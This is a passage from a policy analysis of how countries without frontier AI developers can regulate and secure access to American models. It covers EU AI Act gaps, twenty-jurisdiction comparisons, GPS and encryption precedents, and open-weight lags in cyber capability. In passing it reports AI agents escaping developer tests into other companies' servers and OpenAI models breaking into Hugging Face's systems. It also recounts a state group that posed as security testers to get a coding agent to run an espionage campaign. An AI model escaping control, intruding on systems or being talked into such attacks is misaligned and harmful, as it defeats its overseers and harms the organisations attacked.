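The summer's incidents also exposed a gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another provision exempts testing before that point. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that these exclusions mean the Act does not cover the escapes.

The Commission can reply by pointing to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic do sell in Europe. The companies must keep those models secure and reduce their risks, so the Commission can ask whether the practices that failed in the tests also protect European customers. If an escaped model was a version of one already on sale, the exemption would hardly help its developer. A weaker reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers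 is plainly in the real world. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident well.

The Act is harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own staff. Its preamble exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that helps build the next commercial model is essential to that product, but this reading is untested.

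A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the AI Office once it knows that training will cross the systemic-risk threshold, so officials may hear of the model before its release. They have no right to this notice when the company reserves a model for American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September, or never sells it at all. Companies tend to hold back the models they consider most dangerous, so European law gives regulators the least power over the models they most want to examine.

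### How twenty jurisdictions compare

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar laws in 19 dependent states and the EU. The states include France, Japan, Britain, India, Peru and Nigeria. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and proposals. AI models extracted much of the text, and outside experts helped check the results.

They recorded each provision separately under four headings: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and reports of serious incidents. Where a complete search of a country's documents found nothing under a heading, they recorded the absence as a finding. They left out defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

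| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active under at least three of the four headings | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with some provision under all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision under every heading | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22 per cent |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | Three-quarters |
| Responsible bodies whose mandates are older than general-purpose AI | Four-fifths |
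| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to evaluate models | None |

The 22 per cent figure needs some care because the sample includes strategies and proposals, which cannot bind anyone, and a minor reporting rule counts as much as a major one. The last row is firmer evidence because it is based on a search for one particular duty. Some governments have set up bodies that evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

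Existing duties mostly fall on the companies and agencies that use AI, which regulators were already supervising for other reasons. Prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. An authority with only these rules usually cannot act until someone causes harm.

### South Korea, Brazil and Kenya

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the science ministry. The act lets the company decide how to examine its model, which may be why Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to evaluate.

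The Korean law is also easy to escape or ignore. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would fall below the law's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024. It would require developers of general-purpose models to test for and reduce foreseeable risks before release, with fines of up to 50 million reais, or 2 per cent of a company group's Brazilian revenue. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating. Meanwhile, the national council that oversees Brazil's courts issued binding rules in 2025 for the courts' use of AI. These rules can stop a judge from relying on an unchecked summary, but they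 don't oblige a foreign developer to change the model that wrote it.

Of the countries in the sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. Kenya also has the lowest score, 3.42 against France's 8.15, on a composite measure that includes economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomacy. A developer would lose little revenue by leaving Kenya, so the government could lose access to its models if it passed a strict law that no other country shared. Kenya would be more likely to keep that access if it copied the European duties closely, since developers could reuse the tests and documents prepared for the EU, or if it legislated together with its neighbours.

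### New paperwork or a different model

Schwab and colleagues report an objection to the Brussels effect from a 2026 paper by Christoph, who argues that a developer can satisfy the EU without changing its product. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and running a weaker system elsewhere made little economic sense. With AI, Christoph argues, the model is the expensive part, and it can stay the same everywhere. The company can write thorough risk assessments for European customers and disclose the minimum to everyone else. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

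A 2025 paper by Iradukunda, which Schwab and colleagues also cite, takes the opposite view of the Code of Practice. It argues that signatories will treat the Code as their minimum standard worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model as a whole and separate versions for each market would cost too much.

The two papers are partly talking about different measures:

| Measure | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
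|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and customers | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Tests before release | Hardly, since all markets share the same weights |
| Safety training and choice of training data | Only by maintaining a second version of the model |
| Protection of the weights against theft | No |

The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that lack adequate safeguards even if their makers never intended such images. The preamble's examples of safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which change the model, and output filters and usage restrictions, which can work without changing it.

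An earlier case suggests that companies will make some changes everywhere and others only where the law requires them. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people. That month X, under pressure from several governments, stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating similar images, but only in countries where those images are illegal.

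Iradukunda is right about the design of the Code's safety chapter, but the chapter lets each developer choose how much risk to accept. A company can therefore follow the Code and release the same model it would have released without it. No developer is publicly known to have retrained or held back a model because of the Code. If one did either, it would be hard to attribute the decision to the Code, because California's Senate Bill 53 also imposes safety duties on frontier developers.

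### Leicht's case against regulating developers

Leicht, who wants middle powers to negotiate for access, thinks their attempts to constrain frontier developers were always marginal and are now counterproductive. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that European technology rules spread abroad when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case, and that states without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but get few of its gains. He wants middle powers to regulate how organisations use AI instead of trying to constrain its developers.

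The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but its duties and enforcement powers for general-purpose models began on schedule, so the charge of delay is weaker than it first appears. The incidents of summer 2026 have also changed the politics, and Anthropic's chief executive now wants American law to require outside tests. A developer that accepts such tests at home has less reason to resist them in the EU.

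Leicht's point about fragile enforcement is stronger. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case the following month, so such threats do not always deter it. But it has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, and sending questionnaires is not evidence that it would.

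Developers can also respond by withholding their models. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That September it excluded European companies from the licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. The main dispute concerned data protection, so this is not direct evidence about the AI Act, but it shows that a developer may withhold even a free model from a large market.

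Italy had more success when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The Italian regulator had won changes for people in other countries too, although OpenAI did not have to build a different model.

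How much a boycott would hurt depends on the product. Losing a chatbot for a month would be a nuisance, but losing the best tool for finding software flaws for that long could leave a power grid exposed. A regulator can lower the risk of a boycott by publishing its requirements well before they apply and by accepting tests a developer has already done for another government. Schwab and colleagues add that governments can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to prohibit. For example, a country could give its existing evaluation body the power to demand a correction.

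Leicht's alternative, regulating use, is cheaper and much less likely to provoke a developer or the US government. A health ministry can require hospitals to test a model before doctors rely on it, whoever made it. But such rules work only on organisations that obey them, so they don't protect against a foreign criminal who uses the same model to attack the hospital, or an agent that escapes from its developer's tests.

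## Can a supplier state's promise of access be trusted?

Supporters of negotiation think a supplier state can make access reliable enough for a ministry to build on, as long as the terms are clear and the supplier gets something in return. Those who would rather train a model or store published weights think a supplier state would not keep any such promise in a serious security scare. After the June 2026 directive, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

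### Why a supplier would keep access open

Developers need their foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's draft share prospectus. According to Reuters' reporting on the same document, relayed in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and it cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that or must pay for it regardless of use. Losing its foreign customers would cut its revenue by about a third but leave most of those costs in place.

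The US government has a stake in the AI boom, although it does not owe that money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that AI investment is based on an assumption of rapid adoption, which sudden controls put in doubt.

Washington also has to consider Chinese competition. In July 2026 the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so every unpredictable interruption in access to American models gives companies and governments a reason to switch to Chinese ones. Chinese firms then gain both sales and influence over technical standards.

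Rivals saw an opportunity. The day after the directive, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to the American action. Models take longer than a few days to train, so the directive probably changed the timing and advertising more than the products. It is also unclear how many customers left. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that China has home-grown models but Europe has "no real answer", and customers without an alternative put little pressure on a supplier.

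Allies can withhold cooperation as well as money. The United States wants their help to keep chipmaking equipment from China and to test AI models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that volatile American controls undercut global work on AI safety. Rasser adds that allies increasingly see American export decisions as weapons and are finding ways around them.

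### Why it would keep the power to cut access

The best security argument for discretion comes from a case Anthropic detected in September 2025. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the company's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and a few intrusions succeeded. The group used ordinary commercial accounts. A promise to serve every customer in a friendly country would also protect accounts that a hostile intelligence service had opened there.

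Officials also worry about theft. Hoefer mentions the fear that an adversary with access to Mythos could reverse-engineer or distil it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* attributes American licensing partly to a suspicion that Chinese users could use American models against US critical infrastructure.

A government with these fears has good reasons not to bind itself to a promise of access. It cannot know what next year's models will be able to do, and if it publishes exact criteria for a restriction, attackers learn how to avoid meeting them. Even The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, which calls the administration's efforts a mess, finds the wish to act before a catastrophe understandable.

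Some reasons for keeping access conditional have little to do with security. A supplier state can use its power to withhold a model as leverage in negotiations about other matters, such as another country's dealings with China, and it would lose that leverage by making an unconditional promise. Computing capacity is also scarce, and in a shortage the supplier state may want its companies to serve customers at home first.

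These incentives can be put in a simple inequality. An official who considers only the supplier's own interests keeps access open as long as

L > p × H

Cutting off foreigners is worthwhile for a supplier if it loses less by doing so than the harm a serious attack would do, multiplied by the chance that the cut-off would prevent one. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and losing its foreign customers for 18 days would have cost about $76 million at that year's rate. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, cutting access is worthwhile once officials put the chance of preventing it above 0.76 per cent. If the company's foreign revenue were ten times as large, the threshold would be 7.6 per cent.

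The calculation leaves out lost trust, which is probably the largest part of L. But that loss arrives slowly and often falls on a later administration, so officials who have just received a jailbreak report may ignore it. An agreement can raise L by requiring compensation and lower p by having the ally screen its users. It has much less influence over what frightened officials believe about p in the first few hours after a report.

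### GPS: a promise that held

GPS satellite navigation is the best precedent for those who would negotiate for access. A 1996 presidential directive committed the United States to ending Selective Availability, its practice of degrading the civilian signal, by 2006. In February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo because Europe depended on satellites that were "not under European control", according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

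In 2000, President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals six years before the deadline and told civilians to expect up to ten times the accuracy (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). The Washington think tank CSIS attributes the early decision partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo, a European alternative that was still only a plan.

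The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested the promise sixteen months after it was made. On 17 September, the US government said it still had no intention of degrading the signal again. It gave a similar assurance during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, while keeping the ability to deny GPS to enemies inside a war zone. Both notices are in the Interagency GPS Executive Board's *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*. In 2007 the president agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade the signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). The government's history, *Selective Availability*, says this made the decision of 2000 permanent.

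The American promise about GPS survived a security scare, but mostly for reasons that do not apply to AI. *Galileo and GPS* (Nardon, 2002) explained that the United States could not switch GPS off over a limited area, so doing so would hurt its own economy as well as the intended victim. American air traffic controllers and electricity companies needed the accurate signal as much as anyone. AI developers can close one customer's account without affecting others, and in June the Commerce Department let American organisations have Mythos 5 back while foreign governments waited. An extra GPS user also costs the United States nothing, whereas an extra user of a model takes up computing capacity.

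In December 2001 the Pentagon warned European defence ministers that Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system, could conflict with NATO's military systems, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* describes the reaction in Brussels and a warning from the French president, Jacques Chirac, that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave the project up. Transport ministers still agreed to fund Galileo in March 2002, and Europe went on to build it.

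A treaty followed in 2004. The Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* lists binding commitments on trade, open signals and consultation before either side makes a system compulsory. The preamble, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2004), says only that the United States "intends to continue providing" GPS. Washington did not guarantee the service even when its closest allies were building a rival system.

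The US government's promises about GPS became fully convincing only when it gave up the means to break them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a licence for an ally to hold a model's weights on machines it controls. The US government could not then switch off that model, though it could still withhold the next one.

Nardon also describes an older case. In the 1960s the United States routinely offered to launch European satellites, but it then made one launch conditional on the satellite not being a commercial venture. That condition, which protected American business, was enough to make European governments build their own successful rocket, Ariane, even though they had not lost access altogether. This should worry officials who plan to attach many conditions to AI.

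### Encryption and the H20 chip

People usually cite the encryption controls of the 1990s as evidence that restrictions on software fail. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold foreigners web browsers with much weaker protection than the versions they sold at home. Academics published the methods, and programmers abroad wrote their own encryption software. American companies complained about lost sales, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the controls.

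Unlike closed models, open-weight models resemble encryption because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 that way, and its weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The controls on encryption also lasted for most of a decade, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a restriction that fails slowly still harms a country that is locked out while AI improves quickly. The precedent therefore supports storing open weights more than waiting for Washington to lift its controls.

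Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on sales to China. The US government required a licence for it anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision within months, according to Brookings. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the Chinese sales. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

China is a rival and the H20 is hardware, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington would treat Germany's access to a model. It does show that following the published rules did not protect the seller, and that officials were willing to negotiate three months later over an objection they had justified on security grounds. An ally might find that willingness encouraging, but it might also have to pay more for access after each scare. The Chinese reaction suggests that the relationship does not return to what it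 was once access is restored.

June 2026 may have been an aberration. Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, and the administration now has a standing procedure for reviewing models. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reported in July, after access had returned, that lawmakers and regulators were still weighing export controls and licensing requirements for models. AISI's loss of early access in September also supports the pessimistic view, although it lasted only weeks.

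China's promises have been tested even less. Its developers have kept publishing weights, but Compliance Week argues that Beijing could control who receives a finished model by adding only a short list of measures to rules it published in 2023.

### What dependent states could withhold

If a promise's reliability depends on what the supplier would lose by breaking it, dependent states can strengthen the promise by having something the supplier needs. The timings below are rough.

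| Asset | Main holders | When American developers would feel its loss | Weakness as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Months, or years for new machines | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea suffer first |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Weeks to months | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | Korean firms lose their best customers |
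| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | At once, for data centres already there | Most American compute is in the United States |
| Capital | Gulf states, Japan | When developers next raise money | Other investors may replace it |
| Industrial data | Japan, South Korea, Germany | Years | It helps robots more than general-purpose models |
| Markets | EU | Within a few months | A boycott deprives the country's own users |

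Buying power gives a government limited leverage against a cut-off, because once it has lost access to a model it cannot usefully threaten to stop buying it. It would have to threaten something else, such as American companies' cloud contracts or their right to bid for public work. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, allows such measures against a country that uses trade to force a change of policy. It might not cover a cut-off that Washington justified on security grounds without making any demand.

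A host country has more leverage once an American company has built a data centre there. The company can choose among many countries before it invests, but it cannot move a finished data centre, so the host can ask for better terms. This leverage shrinks as the chips age, and a host that seized a data centre or cut off its power would probably never get another.

### A Dutch embargo, step by step

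Lithography is the asset people mention most often, because ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines. If Washington cut Dutch network defenders off from a model, the Dutch government could respond by refusing export licences for those machines.

Nothing would change in American data centres for many months, because chipmakers already own ASML's machines. ASML would be hurt first, by losing sales. If the Dutch government also stopped ASML from sending engineers and spare parts, chip production would start to fall, hurting TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea next. These companies are based in dependent states that had done nothing to the Netherlands. American developers would have to slow their expansion only after Nvidia ran short of chips. Dutch companies that buy chips would face the same shortage.

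The United States could respond much faster. ASML builds part of the machines' light source in San Diego, and Washington could block its export. Brookings notes that American foreign direct product rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that companies make abroad with American technology. Washington could also hold up licences for AI chips, or use any of the other measures with which it might discourage a joint laboratory. American officials know that a Dutch government expecting these responses would not start an embargo over a few weeks without a model.

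The Netherlands restricts what ASML may sell to China, largely at American request. Threatening to relax some of those restrictions would be a smaller threat and easier to believe, since doing so would earn ASML more money and directly undermine American policy. This threat is also limited, because Washington could apply its own rules to the same machines and the Dutch have their own security reasons for the restrictions. But it gives the Netherlands something to bargain with before a crisis, when it can ask for guaranteed access to models as part of a wider deal on chips.

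### Chatham House's advice to specialise

Drawing on the examples of ASML and TSMC, Chatham House advises a middle power with industrial strengths to stop competing across the whole industry and, as a long-term strategy, become indispensable in one part of it. The government would audit its supply chains for promising niches, concentrate investment in one or two of them, and give itself the power to block foreign takeovers. It would then trade the country's products for long-term access to advanced models or compute. Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep DeepMind a major strategic loss and a warning of what happens when a government can't block a takeover.

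The advice to gain leverage through a niche in the AI supply chain is sound for countries that already have a strong position, such as South Korea in memory chips, but it is harder for others to follow. Chatham House concedes that nobody knows which companies will be the equivalents of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s. TSMC has operated since 1987, and a finance ministry would have to back a niche for a decade or more before it produced any leverage. By then, AI may have changed in ways that make the niche unimportant.

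Chatham House also proposes making the trade with frontier AI companies. Such a deal would not bind Washington, so a country with something as valuable as advanced lithography should ask the US government to sign it too.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers gain influence by combining complementary strengths. The Dutch response would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first, and a coalition would help by making them partners in a response they had agreed to beforehand. However, they also depend on American troops or weapons, so they would be reluctant to sign.

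### What would settle the question

American law could make a promise more credible by limiting what officials may do. Rasser proposes an independent agency that would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to give a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the agency's orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Remedies would come in steps. For example, a narrow jailbreak might lead to a repair and closer monitoring while the service continued.

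Under these rules a foreign ministry could still lose access to a model for a month, which is longer than the interruption in June, but it would know the maximum length in advance and could plan its fallback. The proposal also depends on staff. Rasser reports that CAISI, which would form the agency's technical core, has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. By an outside estimate, it needs $84 million a year.

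The test would be a binding US government commitment to an ally, followed by an incident at least as alarming as the June jailbreak. If the ally's agencies kept their access, or regained it within the agreed time, supporters of negotiation would have evidence for AI similar to what GPS users got in September 2001. If the ally lost access along with everyone else, it would be hard to recommend another such agreement. The EU's experience with Mythos 5 doesn't answer the question, because only Anthropic had promised access.

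A few years without incident would prove little, since a promise is easy to keep when nothing has gone wrong. Smaller events could provide evidence sooner. For example, the Commerce Department could respond to the next serious jailbreak by restricting the dangerous function while leaving allied users connected. The United States could also license an allied government to hold a frontier model's weights itself.

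## What a government loses by using weaker models

A broken promise of access matters less if a government loses little by switching to a weaker model. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models are good enough for most business tasks. If so, a stored copy of one would keep most ministries working if access were cut off. But a stored copy may not be enough if, as Leicht argues, small differences between models can decide close contests.

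How much a government loses by using a weaker model depends on the task. Once a model can translate a court ruling accurately, a better one adds little, and a stored copy of the model will translate as well in three years as it does now. But network defense has to improve whenever attackers get a better model. A lag of several months might therefore seriously weaken a ministry's security without affecting its translation work.

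### How Kimi K3 compared with closed models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed official comparison. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's model in July, a week after its release and a few days before its weights were due to be published.

The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

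| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American score on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 was clearly better than the models governments could already download, but far behind the ones they could rent.

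Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted what the testers could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built a route through it. Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in, but not that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

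The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which a foreign customer cannot do. Because of the filter Anthropic added in July, a security team that rents Fable 5 may get less help with a test exploit than the American scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting an exploit. For some security work, the products a ministry can use differ less than the underlying models do.

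### The gap in months

Researchers often measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

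The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that avoids Chinese models, whether out of caution or to stay on good terms with Washington, falls about three months further behind.

Other estimates of the general gap are mostly a little wider. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months for the first part of 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, according to the list in its *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

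CAISI tends to find larger gaps. In June, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability matched that of an OpenAI model from the previous December. FutureSearch cites a CAISI estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro and observes that gaps look wider on less public tests. This may be because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, which would inflate some open-weight models' scores on public tests.

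In cyber security, the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier narrowed in the first half of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

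| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
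| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Washington had barred foreigners from using in June. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Anthropic has since built stronger models, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held. But a government that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could download a model that was comparable, at least on these tests, about five months later.

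Moonshot published those weights less than three weeks after China's Commerce Ministry proposed the export controls that had made an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 look unlikely. The ministry could still block the release of the next model.

A steady gap of a few months can still be a large gap in ability. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader can complete tasks 38 to 57 per cent as long. The estimates of the gap in months cover only models on public sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

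### Cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. A weaker model may be enough for this. The head of the NCSC has warned that AI will at first expose organisations that have neglected the basics, and the AI-run intrusions seen so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, all of which a model from last year can find.

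Attackers' tools are improving quickly. NCSC figures from March show that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. The centre added that the attacks were fairly easy to detect, so a defender who watches the network has a good chance of noticing them even with modest tools.

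The division between routine and frontier work might look like this:

| Work | Is the best model needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts and summarising incidents | No | The standard is fixed, and staff check the result |
| Finding missing updates and weak passwords | No | The faults are already known |
| Installing security updates quickly | No | Testing and approval take most of the time |
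| Finding unknown flaws in a country's own software | Often | An attacker with a newer model may find them first |
| Rehearsing an attack by a well-equipped state | Yes | An older model cannot show what a newer one would do |

Installing security updates quickly matters more than it used to. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can do this with an open-weight model, and a defender who takes three weeks to install an update gets little protection from having a better model.

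A lag in model capability could hurt a government most when it searches for unknown software flaws. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers knew of, and Google got it repaired before they could use it. Models more than a year older than today's could therefore do valuable work of this kind. But once defenders everywhere have run such models over their software, the remaining flaws will be those the models miss.

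Dependent states also benefit from repairs made abroad. If an American company uses early access to a new model to repair its operating system, a hospital in Lisbon gets the same update as one in Chicago. But nobody in America will repair Portugal's tax software or the control system of its power grid. A government without the newest model should probably spend most of its own effort on software that only its country uses.

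Two pilots in which the British government used frontier AI to check its own systems helped staff find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is only weak evidence of what a government would lose by using a model a few months older, because the older model might have found most of the same faults.

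The best real example of a weaker model used in defence comes from Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face also has many AI engineers, so its success is better evidence of what a skilled team can do with GLM-5.2 than of what a typical ministry could do.

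The one advantage of weaker models is their lower price. AISI estimated that an attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A security team with a fixed budget can run a cheap model far more often, which helps because models often succeed on a later attempt. But more attempts do not help when a task is beyond the model's ability. Kimi K3, for example, seems to have been unable to use the V8 flaws to run code.

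Cyber defenders face growing pressure whichever models a government uses. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures called "Black October" and cites press reports that emergency responders were under strain. More flaws than usual need fixing, and a country with few engineers may run short of people to fix them before the ability of its models becomes the limit.

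### Armed forces

Less is public about how far allied armed forces rely on American models. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and uses AI, including language models, to help commanders interpret it. Palantir is an American company, so the system's supplier is subject to American law. By contrast, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 with Mistral, whose models will run on French infrastructure.

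The clearest precedent for withdrawal during a war involves satellite imagery. In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to enter peace talks, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to an American imagery service. No comparable case involving a language model is publicly known, but closing an AI account would be just as simple.

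Unlike a peacetime cut-off, a wartime one is most likely to come when an ally needs the model most, because that is also when the supplier is most likely to object to how the ally is fighting and withdraw access. Multiplying the average chance of a cut-off by the average loss, as an economist might for an office outage, would therefore understate the expected loss.

Replacing a military system also takes time. When President Trump ordered American agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, he gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. If the best-funded armed forces in the world need months to change supplier in an orderly way, a smaller ally could not do it within days during a military campaign.

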